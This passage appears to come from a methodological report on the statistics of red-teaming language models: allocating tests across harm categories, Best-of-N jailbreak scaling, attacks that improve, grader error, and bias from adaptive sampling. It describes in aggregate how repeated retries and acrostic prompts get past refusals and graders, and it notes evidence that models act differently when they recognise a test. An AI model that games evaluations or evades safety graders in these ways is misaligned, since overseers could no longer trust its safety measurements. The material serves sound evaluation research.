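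Published correlations between answers to the same prompt vary too much for an evaluator to reuse one. In *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of which people language models mention, 120 prompts received 20 answers each. The correlation within prompts was 0.258, so the 2,400 answers carried as much information as 407 independent ones. *SHARP* (2026) found that the choice of prompt explained 25.8 percent of the variance in scores for social harm. A second analysis of the same scores put the variance between prompts near zero, although the most extreme scores did cluster by prompt. An evaluator should therefore estimate ρ from the run itself and compute standard errors by template. *The Machine's Internal Clock* (2026) does this for 6,684 test items built from 115 templates.

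Repeating a prompt is usually a poor use of tests for estimating a category's rate, since three responses to one prompt are less informative than one response to each of three prompts. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) recommends at least three responses per prompt because a single response from Llama 3.1 8B matched the majority verdict of 20 responses only 92.5 percent of the time. That recommendation is sensible for someone who needs a verdict on each prompt.

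### A campaign is one trial

Tests depend on each other most when a tester builds each probe on the answer to the previous one. Kaur (2026) argues in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that an expert who sends a hundred such probes has run only one trial. A second trial requires starting again with a different operator or random seed and carrying nothing over from the first.

If each campaign counts as one trial, 3,000 messages in campaigns of 100 provide only 30 trials, so T is 30. Suppose a campaign succeeds 60 percent of the time in category A and 45 percent in category B. If these were the two finalists, Successive Rejects would give each seven campaigns, and B would come out ahead about 28 percent of the time. Reducing that chance to 1 percent would take about 117 campaigns in each category, or 23,400 messages for the two.

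Readers can easily confuse the units in a published result. Kaur gives the example of the model card for Anthropic's Claude 2, which reports that 4 of 328 prompts drew a response worse than a fixed refusal. But Anthropic sampled five responses per prompt, 1,640 in all, and did not report how many were harmful. Readers can therefore estimate the share of vulnerable prompts, but not the rate of harmful responses that users would experience.

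### Attackers who learn

In a campaign, testers use what they learn only within the same trial. If they carry lessons from one trial to the next, the category's rate rises as they test it. In *Explore, Establish, Exploit*, Casper, Lin and colleagues (2023) trained one language model to write prompts that drew toxic text from another, GPT-2-xl. The share of toxic outputs rose from under 1 percent without prompts to 31 percent with those prompts.

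This can mislead an elimination rule, depending on when the improvement comes. Suppose category E's rate starts at 2 percent, reaches 20 percent after 400 attempts and stays there, while the rates of the other five categories don't change. E is then the weakest category for any attacker willing to make 400 attempts.

If E's rate rises steadily, Successive Rejects handles it well. By the first elimination, at 256 tests, E has averaged 7.8 percent, more than C, D or F. By 768 tests it has averaged 15.3 percent, compared with 12 percent for A, and the rule picks E as the weakest category more than nine times out of ten. Equal allocation does worse here because E's average over 500 tests is only 12.8 percent, and A looks weaker about 35 percent of the time.

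The outcome is very different if the testers make no progress for 400 attempts and then find a technique that works 20 percent of the time. After 256 tests, E's observed rate is still about 2 percent. Successive Rejects drops E at that point in about 18 percent of runs, and usually drops it at the next elimination in the rest. Only about one run in a hundred reaches the 401st attempt. UGapE with a = 1 would stop after about 100. Even with equal allocation, an evaluator who looked only at the overall average would miss the change, because that average is 5.6 percent after 500 tests, while the last 125 tests would average 16.4 percent.

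Bandit theorists use the term "rising bandits" for options that improve with use. *Best Arm Identification for Stochastic Rising Bandits* (Mussi, Montenegro and colleagues, 2023) defines the best option as the one that would have the highest average after T pulls if the whole budget went to it. The best option can therefore change with the budget. In the steady version of the example, A is the weakest category for an attacker with 200 attempts, and E is the weakest for one with 400.

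Their methods assume that an option's average never falls and that each improvement is no larger than the one before, a condition called concavity. Under these assumptions, the rate at attempt T lies between its current value and the value it would reach if it kept growing at its recent pace.

Rising Successive Rejects (R-SR) uses the lower limit. It keeps the original timetable but compares only the most recent results, for instance the last quarter of each option's tests. This protects against old results that no longer apply, but makes the method less accurate when the rates are stable. In the original example, the final comparison between A and B would use 192 tests each instead of 768, and the chance of naming B would rise from 2.7 percent to about 17 percent.

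R-UCBE, an optimistic rule, uses the upper limit by extending the recent trend to the end of the budget. This doesn't work for yes-or-no results. After 256 tests in a category, with T = 3,000, one more harmful response among the last 64 would raise the projected rate by about 68 percentage points. The noise in Mussi and colleagues' main simulation had a standard deviation of 0.01, compared with 0.32 for one test in A. When they raised it to 0.5, R-UCBE chose a wrong option out of five 80 percent of the time, which is no better than guessing.

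R-UCBE and R-SR can both help when there is less noise. In a task to choose the best learning algorithm for film reviews, R-UCBE chose correctly at 9 of 11 budgets, R-SR at 5, and ordinary Successive Rejects at 3. These counts come from one run per budget.

No rule can reliably find the best option if a breakthrough can come arbitrarily late. To prove this, Mussi and colleagues compared two problems. In both, option 2 always averages 0.75. Option 1 averages 0.5 throughout in the first problem, but in the second it jumps to 1 on its very last possible pull. An evaluator could see the difference only by using the entire budget on option 1, and would then have just one noisy result to judge by. Every rule therefore errs at least 22 percent of the time on one of the two problems, however large the budget. Concavity rules out such jumps, but some problems still need a minimum budget before any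 rule can beat guessing. *Algorithm Design and Stronger Guarantees for the Improving Multi-Armed Bandits Problem* (2025) presents a method that guarantees the exact answer only on sufficiently easy problems and otherwise returns an option that isn't too far below the best.

The best remedy is to separate practice from measurement. The testers develop their attacks first, then freeze the procedure and start counting. If practice comes out of the same budget, giving each of the six categories 400 practice attempts would leave 600 tests, and Successive Rejects would then confuse the original A and B about 20 percent of the time. Practising on another model would leave more tests for measurement, but the attacks may not transfer.

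The frozen procedure should include the number of turns and retries. In *MT-JailBench*, Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) found that some attacks lose much of their advantage when every attacker gets the same search budget. A category's measured rate therefore depends partly on the search budget the testers were given.

### Easy targets that run out

Rates can also fall during testing. When Casper and colleagues stopped rewarding their prompt generator for variety, it ended up repeating a few words, and none of the responses were toxic. Human testers can also run out of ideas or use their best ones first.

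A fall can even come from the bookkeeping. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, give every harmful request its own chance of success per attempt, and describe the spread of these chances with a beta distribution, which has two parameters, α and β. Among requests that have resisted N attempts, the average chance that the next attempt succeeds is

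α / (α + β + N).

With α = 0.4 and β = 4, values that Feng and colleagues use in a simulation, the chance that an attempt succeeds is 9.1 percent on the first attempt, 2.8 percent after 10 failures and 0.7 percent after 50. The chance falls because the easy requests have left the pool, not because the model has become safer.

If an evaluator retires each prompt once it succeeds, a category looks safer the more it is tested. This is particularly harmful with optimistic rules, which most often test the categories that look weakest and so lower their measured rates fastest. The evaluator can avoid this by drawing every test from the same distribution of prompts and returning successful prompts to the pool.

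The evaluator also has to fix the number of attempts per request, because changing that number can reverse the ranking. Suppose that 12 percent of requests in category A always succeed and the rest never do, while every request in category B has a 9 percent chance of succeeding on each attempt. A is the weaker category with one attempt per request, at 12 percent against 9, but with fifteen attempts B reaches 76 percent while A stays at 12. Feng and colleagues observed a similar reversal on GPT-4.1-mini, where the attack method that was less successful on the first attempt was ahead by the fifteenth. Running hundreds of attempts per request isn't always necessary, because their prediction method used 100 attempts to estimate the success rate at 1,000 with an average error of under 2 percentage points, compared with 12 for a simple baseline.

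### A model that changes during the evaluation

Developers update models and safeguards, sometimes in response to the testers' findings. Suppose a patch halves every category's rate, lowering A from 12 to 6 percent and B from 9 to 4.5 percent. If the evaluator tests B before the patch and A after it, they will measure 9 percent for B and 6 percent for A, although A is the weaker category both before and after the patch.

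Mixing the categories in random order prevents this as long as they get equal numbers of tests. Elimination rules have an advantage here because they can test all the remaining categories over the same period within a phase. With a gap-based rule, each category's share of the tests can change over time. If A receives 300 tests before the patch and 700 after, while B receives 700 before and 300 after, their averages are 7.8 and 7.65 percent, which are almost equal. Evenly timed tests would have shown 9 and 6.75 percent.

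Testing categories in random order doesn't help if a patch during the evaluation fixes only category A. A could still have the highest average failure rate over the whole evaluation, even though the patched model fails most often in category B. Ideally, the evaluator should freeze the model version, including any filters around it, until testing ends. If this is impossible, the evaluator should record the version with every result and restart the comparison after an update.

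### Testing against an adversary

The most cautious approach assumes nothing about how rates change. In *Best of both worlds*, Abbasi-Yadkori, Bartlett and colleagues (2026) imagine an adversary who, before testing begins, writes a table with an outcome for every category at every step. At each step the evaluator sees only the entry for the category they test, and they must name the category with the highest average over the whole table.

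Such a table can easily make an elimination rule fail. Suppose A produces no harmful responses during the first 1,536 tests and then fails 24.6 percent of the time, so that its average is still 12 percent. Successive Rejects almost always drops A at the first elimination, before its failures begin.

Choosing a category at random for every test avoids this problem, since the adversary cannot predict which entries the evaluator will see. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues proved that, up to constants, no rule does better against the worst tables. Random choice has an error of at most K × exp(−3T/(28H)), where H is K divided by the square of the smallest gap. For the six categories, H is 6,667, so about 298,000 tests are enough to guarantee an error of at most 5 percent.

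The price of this safety is giving up the savings from adaptive allocation when the rates are in fact stable. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues asked whether one rule could be best in both situations, and proved that in general it can't. They measure the difficulty of a stable problem for a rule that must also resist an adversary as

(1 / smallest gap) × the largest value of (rank / gap).

This measure always lies between H2, the hardness for Successive Rejects, and the H of random testing. For the six categories it equals H2, at 2,222, so by this measure robustness adds no difficulty. When the gaps grow only with the square root of the rank, it can exceed H2 by a factor of √(K/2), or about 1.7 for six categories.

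Their rule, P1, ranks the categories before each test and picks the one at rank k with a probability proportional to 1/k. With six categories, the top-ranked category gets 41 percent of the tests, and the others get 20, 14, 10, 8 and 7 percent. The rule weights each harmful response by 1 divided by the probability of testing its category, so a response from the lowest-ranked category counts six times as much as one from the top-ranked category. This weighting keeps the estimated totals unbiased while the shares change.

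In the original example, if A and B held the top two ranks throughout, P1 would name B about 3 percent of the time, close to the rate for Successive Rejects. Early ranking errors would raise this rate somewhat. P1 never drops a category, so it is a reasonable choice when the evaluator cannot freeze the model. Its formal guarantee is again of little use in planning, because against an adversary the error bound falls to 5 percent only at about a million tests.

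The theorems also assume that the adversary sets the table of results in advance and doesn't react to the tests. This assumption fails when a developer patches whatever the testers find, or when attackers improve only in the categories they practise.

### Re-testing dropped categories

A simpler precaution is to save some tests to recheck the eliminated categories at the end. Suppose the evaluator reserves 300 of the 3,000 tests, 75 each for C, D, E and F, and reopens the comparison if any of these categories produces at least ten harmful responses. This check would miss a category whose rate has risen to 20 percent about 5 percent of the time, and would raise a false alarm for one still at 5 percent about 0.5 percent of the time. Leaving 2,700 tests for Successive Rejects raises the chance of confusing A and B from 2.7 to 3.4 percent.

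Re-testing catches changes in the model but not a weakness that takes 400 attempts to discover. If anyone suspects such a weakness in a category, the evaluator has to set aside enough attempts to find it, regardless of the early results. Re-testing also doesn't help with attacks that nobody on the team has thought of, because the new tests come from the same people and templates.

None of these precautions helps if the model behaves differently when it recognises a test. *Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) gives tentative evidence of this. With 20 test items, presenting a prompt as part of an evaluation changed refusals differently in instruction-tuned models than in base models, but the result was of borderline statistical significance (p = 0.050, or 0.062 with a second method). If the effect is real, every test in a category shares the same distortion, so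 running more tests only gives a more precise estimate of the wrong rate. The same applies to anything else that stays fixed throughout, such as the sampling temperature or a grader's consistent mistakes. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) concludes that the influence of such factors shrinks only when evaluators average over several designs. For test recognition, that would mean repeating part of the comparison between A and B with prompts that look like ordinary use, and checking whether A is still the weaker category.

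## Are measured rates comparable from one category to another?

An error that affects every category equally may leave the ranking intact, but one that differs between categories can make the wrong category look weakest. As Kaur points out, a harm rate depends on the attack procedure, the scoring rule, the assumed attacker and the way the evaluator samples prompts, as well as on the model. If an expert gets fifty attempts at each fraud request and a novice gets one attempt at each self-harm request, fraud may appear to be the weakest category only because its test was harder.

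### What a fair comparison requires

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) sets two conditions for comparing attack success rates, the shares of attacks that a grader counts as successful. The paper is about comparing models and attack methods, but both conditions also apply to comparing harm categories.

Rates from two categories are comparable only if the quantities they estimate are worth comparing (conceptual coherence). Each rate estimates a probability that depends on what counts as success, which requests the attacker wants answered, and what the attacker may do. If one category's rate is per attempt and another's is per fifty attempts, even perfect measurements would not show which category is weaker. The prompts and grader used must also measure the quantity that the evaluator has defined (measurement validity).

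A category's success rate may not be a valid measure of harm if few of its prompts are clearly harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues re-examined an earlier jailbreak study that used ten prompts for each of 16 policy categories and reported success rates above 80 percent on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for political activities. Answering would have clearly broken OpenAI's policy for only one of the ten prompts in that category. Seven were borderline and two were clearly harmless. An adaptive rule would have sent many of its tests to this category and mostly measured how readily the models answer permitted questions.

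Measured rates may not be comparable when categories use different standards for harm. When Wan and colleagues labelled responses by hand, they counted instructions for weapons or hacking as harmful even if the steps would not work, but counted fake news only if it could plausibly cause harm. This policy is sensible, but it sets a lower bar for weapons than for fake news, so a higher rate for weapons doesn't by itself show a weaker safeguard.

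Kaur accepts much of this criticism but denies that it makes the tests worthless. For any fixed scoring rule, statistical conclusions hold for the rate that the rule produces. One evaluator can therefore establish that category A is the weakest with a particular set of prompts, attack procedure and grader, and another can check it. That result is little guide to ordinary use, so Yu and colleagues recommend calling such figures "empirical rates" instead of probabilities.

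Even with a fixed procedure, harmful responses may not be most common in category A. Chouldechova and colleagues stress that standardising the whole set-up is not enough, because the grader's error rates can still differ. The same attack can also be more effective in one category than another. Role-play, for instance, may suit self-harm conversations better than weapons questions. Running the same tests on a second model helps to detect this. If both models fail on 40 percent of the prompts in one category, the failure rate may be due more to the prompts than to the model. However, this comparison shows where the model is weak relative to the second model, which may not be where it fails most often.

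### When the grader makes more mistakes in one category

So far, the definition of a category's rate has relied on the grader's verdict. From here on, the "true rate" means the share of responses that a careful human reviewer would call harmful, since those are the responses developers usually care about.

Suppose the true rates are 12 percent in A and 9 percent in B, as before. The grader catches 90 percent of the harmful responses in both categories, a share known as its sensitivity. But it wrongly flags 1 percent of the harmless responses in A and 5 percent of those in B. The measured rate is

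sensitivity × true rate + false-alarm rate × (1 − true rate).

For A, this gives 0.9 × 0.12 + 0.01 × 0.88, or 11.7 percent. For B, it gives 0.9 × 0.09 + 0.05 × 0.91, or 12.7 percent. B now appears to be the weaker category, and running more tests increases confidence in this wrong answer.

| Tests in each of A and B | Chance that B appears weaker |
|---|---|
| 500 (equal allocation) | 68% |
| 768 (Successive Rejects) | 72% |
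| 1,042 (H1-balanced schedule) | 75% |
| 10,000 | 98% |

False alarms matter so much because about nine in ten responses are harmless. A false-alarm rate of only 3.9 percent in B would make the two measured rates equal.

If the grader had the same error rates in both categories, it would still rank them correctly in the long run, but this would take more tests. With 90 percent sensitivity and a 5 percent false alarm rate in both, the measured gap shrinks from 3 points to 2.55. Separating A from B with a 1 percent risk of error then takes about 2,000 tests in each category instead of 1,130. With the error rates of the grader that Goel and colleagues chose for their jailbreak test, it would take about 9,700.

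Real graders' error rates do differ this much between categories. Hu, Wei and Atluri (2026), in *From Prompt Risk to Response Risk*, had people label 1,250 responses from GPT-4 and GPT-5.1 for four kinds of harm, and then had GPT-5 grade the same responses. The table is calculated from their error counts.

| Category | Harmful according to people | Flagged by GPT-5 | Harmful responses caught | False alarms |
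|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 58 | 47 | 41% | 1.9% |
| Hate | 37 | 67 | 49% | 4.0% |
| Violence | 33 | 139 | 64% | 9.7% |
| Self-harm | 18 | 50 | 39% | 3.5% |

Sexual content drops from first place to last, and violence moves from third to first. A second grader, DeepSeek V3.1, would have put hate first, with about 53 flagged responses. Most of GPT-5's false alarms were safe texts that mentioned something harmful, such as refusals or advice on getting help in a crisis. Most of the harmful texts it missed were framed as educational or explanatory. The human labels are also imperfect, because a single annotator labelled more than half of the responses.

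Wan and colleagues found similar patterns when they ran eight graders on the same 1,040 responses. OpenAI's moderation tool has no category for misinformation, and 23 of its 35 misses were responses to misinformation requests. It also flagged many plain refusals, mostly of requests for bombs or other weapons. An evaluator who relied on this tool would tend to overestimate a model's weakness on weapons and underestimate its weakness on misinformation.

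The attack method can affect the grader too. In *Who Judges the Judges?*, all seven graders caught fewer unsafe responses when the prompts used acrostics, which hide a message in the first letters of a text. If testers used such an attack in only one category, that category could look safer than it is.

### Correcting the measured rates

If the evaluator knows the grader's error rates, they can solve the equation for the true rate, as *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) shows:

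true rate = (measured rate − false-alarm rate) / (sensitivity − false-alarm rate).

This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which dates from 1978. In the example it turns 11.7 and 12.7 percent back into 12 and 9.

The evaluator has to estimate the error rates separately for each category. Using a single pair of error rates for all categories cannot change the ranking, because the formula then subtracts the same amount from every measured rate and divides by the same positive number. With a pooled false-alarm rate of 3 percent, the corrected rates would be 10.0 percent for A and 11.1 percent for B, so B would still be ahead, by slightly more than before the correction.

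Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, studied the same mistake in comparisons between models. On biology exam questions, applying one set of error rates to two models made the better one look worse, and the confidence interval excluded the true value. The bias grows as Youden's J, the grader's sensitivity minus its false-alarm rate, gets smaller. J is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one that guesses. For answers from the same model, one grader had a J of 0.40 in mathematics but only 0.09 in biology, so a grader that works in one subject may be nearly useless in another.

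Estimating the error rates takes human labels. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give the variance of a corrected rate as

[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − r)² × f(1 − f)/m₀ + r² × s(1 − s)/m₁] / (s − f)².

Here p is the measured rate from n tests, r is the corrected rate, s is the sensitivity and f is the false-alarm rate. The numbers of responses that people labelled harmless and harmful are m₀ and m₁. In one published example, about 200 labels give a confidence interval 10 points wide, more than three times the gap between A and B.

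For B, most of the labelling variance comes from uncertainty about false alarms. The best division would assign about 88 percent of B's labels to harmless responses. A random sample comes close to this because 91 percent of B's responses are harmless.

Prediction-powered inference uses the labels more efficiently. As described in *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (Merad, Martinon and Raki, 2026), the evaluator takes the grader's average score over all responses and adds the average difference between human and grader scores on the labelled ones. A refined version also adjusts the grader's weight. A bad grader widens the confidence interval but doesn't invalidate it. In the paper's case study of 568 conversations, the grader classified 65.5 percent as risky, while experts put the figure at 52.5 percent.

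The next table shows the approximate chance of wrongly naming B as the weakest category when using these methods to compare A and B. Each category has 1,042 tests, and humans labeled a random sample of the responses.

| Human labels in each of A and B | Labels alone | Correction formula | Prediction-powered inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 16% | 10% | 7% |
| 500 | 6% | 3.6% | 2.6% |
| 1,042 (all) | 1.3% | 1.3% | 1.3% |

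If the 500 labels came from a separate set of responses, as Lee and colleagues' variance formula assumes, the correction would err about 8 percent of the time, and the evaluator would do better to use the labels alone. With older labels, the correction does have one advantage over prediction-powered inference, which can be biased when harmful responses are more common in the tests than in the labelled set. Lee and colleagues show that the correction remains valid in that situation as long as the grader's error rates are the same in both.

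Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, calculates how many human labels an evaluator needs for a given precision. Even with unlimited automatic verdicts, matching the precision of 1,042 human labels would take about 200 labels in A and 480 in B, where the grader predicts human judgements less well. Kim recommends collecting more labels where the grader predicts poorly, although this reduced the total by at most 12.9 percent in the examples. Merad and colleagues put the cost of expert review at several dollars per item in fields such as healthcare and law, so 500 labels in each of two categories could cost several thousand dollars.

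A bad grader can cause the weakest category to be eliminated early. If the grader caught only 41 percent of the harmful responses in A, A's measured rate would be 5.8 percent. C's would be 5.5 percent if the grader caught 90 percent of its harmful responses and wrongly flagged 1 percent of its harmless ones. An elimination rule would then drop A before C nearly half the time. Labelling responses only in the last remaining categories would save money, but the evaluator needs some labels in every category before the first elimination, especially for responses that the grader marked harmless.

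### One attempt or many

Chouldechova and colleagues describe a published comparison in which one attack method succeeded on 89 percent of requests and another on 31 percent. The first method had 392 responses per request to choose from, while the second had one. With 392 attempts, a request that succeeds only 1 percent of the time has a 98 percent chance of succeeding at least once. In their own experiment, they repeated prompts 50 times without a jailbreak, at a high temperature (a setting that makes responses more random), and succeeded on 83 percent of requests to Llama 2 7B.

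The same thing happens between categories if testers retry more often in some than in others. Even with equal effort, the ranking can reverse as the number of attempts grows, and the beta model from Feng and colleagues makes it possible to calculate when. In that model, the average chance that a request resists N attempts is the product of

(β + k) / (α + β + k), for k from 0 to N − 1.

For large N, the average probability that all N attempts fail shrinks in proportion to N^−α, so α determines how fast the success rate rises with more attempts. The single-attempt success rate is α/(α + β).

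Suppose A has α = 0.12 and β = 0.88, and B has α = 0.18 and β = 1.82. Both pairs are within the range Feng and colleagues commonly found. In A, a few requests succeed almost every time and most almost never do, while the chances of success in B are less extreme.

| Attempts per request | A: at least one success | B: at least one success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12% | 9% |
| 2 | 17.3% | 14.5% |
| 10 | 30.5% | 31.1% |
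| 100 | 47% | 54% |
| 1,000 | 60% | 69% |

At equal effort, B's rate passes A's at the eighth attempt. With unequal effort, the order changes much sooner, since one attempt in A and two in B would give 12 percent for A and 14.5 percent for B. At equal effort, A is weaker against someone who asks once, and B is weaker against someone whose script keeps trying. An evaluator who cares about both attackers can report both rates.

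*Beyond Attack Success Rate* (Menon and Cheng, 2026) includes effort in the score. A success on the first call to the model counts as 1, and later successes lose up to 0.2, in proportion to the square of the number of extra calls. A category in which 14 percent of requests succeed, all on the last permitted call, would score 11.2 percent and rank below one in which 12 percent succeed on the first call. The size of the penalty is a choice, and a small enough one would restore the original order. Menon and Cheng recommend reporting the ordinary success rate alongside the discounted one, which lets readers see how much the penalty matters.

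### Where one category ends and the next begins

A harmful response doesn't always fall in the same category as the request. When Wan and colleagues asked Llama 3 for fake news, the model wrote an absurd story about pirates. Two graders flagged the story as violence, while two others treated it as parody. The evaluator needs a rule for whether such a result counts towards misinformation, violence, both or neither.

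Hu and colleagues scored every response on all four of their categories. Of the 33 violent responses, 14 came from prompts that contained no violent content. An evaluator who counted only violent responses to violent prompts would miss those 14.

The ranking of categories also depends on the denominator. Hate ranked second by the number of harmful responses, but last by the share of harmful prompts that drew a response harmful in the same way (7.3 percent, compared with 11.3 percent for self-harm). The annotators had written 329 hateful prompts and only 106 about self-harm, so the model had far more chances to fail on hate.

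One weakness can also appear in several categories. If a model complies with harmful requests more often when they are presented as fiction, the category with the most fiction prompts may look weakest, even though its subject matter has little effect. Testers can avoid this by writing one prompt from each template for every category and counting failures by template as well as by category.

Even when categories don't overlap, the way an evaluator divides harms can determine which category is weakest. Suppose A is fraud. Half its prompts ask for phishing emails and succeed 20 percent of the time, and half ask for fake investment offers and succeed 4 percent, so A's rate is 12 percent. If the evaluator splits A, phishing becomes the new weakest category, while the rate for investment fraud falls well below B's. The table also shows a split of B and a merger of A with F, the safest category.

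| Division | Weakest category | Second weakest |
|---|---|---|
| Original | A, 12% | B, 9% |
| A split into halves with rates of 20% and 4% | Phishing, 20% | B, 9% |
| B split into one third at 21% and two thirds at 3% | The smaller part of B, 21% | A, 12% |
| A and F merged in equal parts | B, 9% | A and F together, 6.5% |

Splitting A makes the search easier, because phishing's rate is 11 points higher than B's. About 110 tests in each would separate them with a 1 percent risk of error, instead of the 1,130 needed for A and B. But the mix of prompts can change which category ranks weakest, even if the categories stay the same. If phishing made up only a fifth of the fraud prompts, A's rate would be 7.2 percent and B would be the weakest category.

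Harm categories have no single correct level of detail. *Who Judges the Judges?* starts from 269 specific risks and groups them into seven categories. If 3,000 tests were split evenly among the 269 risks, each would get only about 11. A practical approach is to define the categories before testing, so that each matches something the developer would fix separately, such as one policy or safeguard.

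Splitting a category after seeing the results is risky, because chance alone can make one part look weak. If an evaluator divided A's 500 tests at random into ten groups of 50, the worst group would show a rate of about 19 percent on average, although the true rate in all ten is 12 percent. An evaluator who finds a part that looks weak should test it again with new prompts before treating it as a separate category.

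## What can be reported about each category after adaptive sampling?

An adaptive evaluation can identify the weakest category correctly and still give a misleading rate for it. Both the number of tests in each category and the choice of headline rate depend on the results. Either dependence can bias the observed rates, even if the grader is perfect and the tests are independent. Categories dropped early have too few tests to show whether they are safe.

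### How adaptive testing biases the rates

*Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias* (Nie, Tian and colleagues, 2017) works through an example with two categories and three tests. The evaluator tests each category once, then runs the third test on the category with the higher observed rate, or on the first category if the rates are equal.

Suppose the first category is A, with a true rate of 12 percent, and the other is B, with 9 percent. B gets a second test only if its first response was harmful and A's was harmless. B's observed rate is then 100 percent, and the second test usually pulls it down to 50. If B's first response was harmless, its observed rate stays at zero, because B never gets the test that could correct it. High early results are diluted and low ones are not, so B's observed rate is too low on average. With p for A's rate and q for B's, the biases are

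A: −½ × p(1 − p) × q, and B: −½ × q(1 − q) × (1 − p).

Over many repetitions, A's observed rate averages 11.5 percent and B's only 5.4. B suffers more because A wins the ties.

Nie and colleagues proved that the bias is never upwards for a large class of rules, including common optimistic rules and Thompson sampling, if the evaluator looks at one particular category after a set number of tests. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2019), in *Are sample means in multi-armed bandits positively or negatively biased?*, give a formula for its size:

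bias = −(covariance of the observed rate and the number of tests) / (average number of tests).

Under an elimination rule, more harmful responses can only keep a category in testing longer, so the covariance is positive and the bias is downwards. The bias is small in the six-category example, where the H1-balanced schedule lowers F's average by less than a tenth of a point. It is larger under a badly tuned optimistic rule. With UCB-E at a = 0.076, the runs that stop testing A after ten harmless responses are enough to lower its average from 12 to about 8.7 percent.

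Reporting only the category that looks weakest overstates its rate, even though each category's observed rate is too low on average. In the three-test case, if the evaluator names the category with the higher observed rate (A if they tie), the reported rate averages 16.3 percent, while the true rate of the named category averages only 11.7 percent. The reported rate is too high because the evaluator picks whichever category happened to look worse.

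With 3,000 tests and the H1-balanced schedule, this selection adds only about 0.04 points on average. But in the rare runs that wrongly name B, B's observed rate averages about 10.5 percent instead of 9, which makes B look worse than it is. The effect is much larger when there are many similar options. In the random split of A's 500 tests into ten groups, the worst group's observed rate averaged about 19 percent.

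Stopping when a failure appears also raises the observed rate. Shin and colleagues show that if an evaluator tests a category with true rate p until its first harmful response, the observed rate averages p × ln(1/p)/(1 − p). For F, whose true rate is 1 percent, the average is 4.7 percent. They also prove that under lil'UCB, a fixed-confidence optimistic rule, the average observed rate of the selected category is always higher than its true rate.

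### Intervals that allow for adaptive testing

An ordinary 95 percent confidence interval assumes that the evaluator fixed the number of tests in advance. If they check the interval after every test and stop when they like the result, the interval misses the true rate more than 5 percent of the time. A confidence sequence is a series of intervals, one after each test, with a 95 percent chance that *all* of them contain the true rate. *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences* (Howard, Ramdas and colleagues, 2018) shows that this guarantee holds no matter how the evaluator decides when to stop, and that the intervals can be less than twice as wide as ordinary ones.

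In *Confidence sequences for sampling without replacement*, Waudby-Smith and Ramdas (2020) construct intervals by choosing a prior before testing, updating it to a posterior after each test, and keeping every rate at which the prior density is less than 20 times the posterior density. The guarantee holds even if the prior is a poor guess, but the intervals are wider. The table shows the intervals that a uniform prior gives for typical results of the H1-balanced schedule.

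| Category | Harmful responses | Ordinary 95% interval | Confidence sequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 125 of 1,042 | 10.1–14.1% | 8.6–16.0% |
| B | 94 of 1,042 | 7.4–10.9% | 6.1–12.6% |
| C | 20 of 391 | 3.1–7.8% | 2.0–10.2% |
| D | 7 of 232 | 1.2–6.1% | 0.5–8.9% |
| E | 3 of 163 | 0.4–5.3% | 0.1–8.5% |
| F | 1 of 126 | 0.0–4.3% | 0.0–7.8% |

The schedule correctly identifies A as the weakest category in almost 99 percent of evaluations, yet the intervals for A and B overlap. The order of C, D, E and F is even less certain. An evaluator can report that A is probably the weakest category, but shouldn't publish a ranking of the other five.

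Each row has its own 5 percent risk of error. To limit the risk of any error across all six rows to 5 percent, the evaluator can allow each row a sixth of that risk, which widens the intervals further. *Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence* (2026) combines confidence sequences for several options in this way and stops testing once the best option is clearly separated from the rest.

Elimination schedules allow narrower intervals. Under the H1-balanced schedule, a category can finish with only one of five test counts, all known in advance. If the evaluator uses an ordinary 99 percent interval at each count, the chance that any of the five misses the true rate is at most 5 percent. For A, the margin is about 2.6 percentage points either way instead of 3.7.

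A Bayesian evaluator can report the posterior. As Kher and colleagues point out, it remains valid when earlier results determine which test comes next. But it depends on the prior, and the prior matters a lot when failures are rare. After 126 harmless responses in F, the estimated rate is 0.8 percent with a uniform prior and 0.4 percent with the Jeffreys prior, another standard choice when there are no particular expectations.

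### What a clean result rules out

If a category produces harmful responses at rate p, the chance of n harmless responses in a row is (1 − p)^n. The highest rate that would produce such a run at least 5 percent of the time is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is close to 3/n because the natural logarithm of 20 is about 3. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend this approximation, called the rule of three, to surgeons who have not seen a particular complication in a series of more than 30 operations.

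The H1-balanced schedule gives F 126 tests. At F's true rate of 1 percent, there is a 28 percent chance that none of them produces a harmful response, which would show only that F's rate is probably below 2.4 percent. Equal allocation would give F 500 tests, with less than a 1 percent chance of no harmful responses, and that result would show that the rate is probably below 0.6 percent. The 126 tests are enough to show that F is not the weakest category, but too few to show that the model handles F safely.

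A run with no failures cannot show that the failure rate is zero. Chang (2026) makes this point about sequential tests in general in *Practical Boundary Degeneracy and Reverse-Martingale Limits in Sequential Binary Models*, and recommends stopping only when the estimate is near zero, has little uncertainty and has stopped changing.

The 2.4 percent limit needs no correction for early stopping if the evaluator reports it only for categories with no failures. A category with no failures after 163 tests also had none after 126, so checking again adds no new chance of a false claim. If the evaluator wants an interval that is valid for any number of failures, the confidence sequence gives a limit of 6.0 percent after 126 tests without a failure. A prior that favours low rates, with density proportional to (1 − p)^19, would lower this to 3.9 percent, but the evaluator must choose it before testing.

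Kaur, of APIsec Research Labs, asks how strongly a clean result should change someone's mind. Suppose a category's rate is either p or half of p. Each harmless response is slightly more likely at the lower rate, so n of them multiply the odds in its favour by

[(1 − p/2)/(1 − p)]^n.

For p = 1 percent, 126 clean tests multiply the odds by 1.9, and 500 multiply them by 12. The table gives the number of independent clean tests needed for different standards of evidence.

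| Standard | p = 1% | p = 0.1% | p = 0.01% | p = 0.001% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
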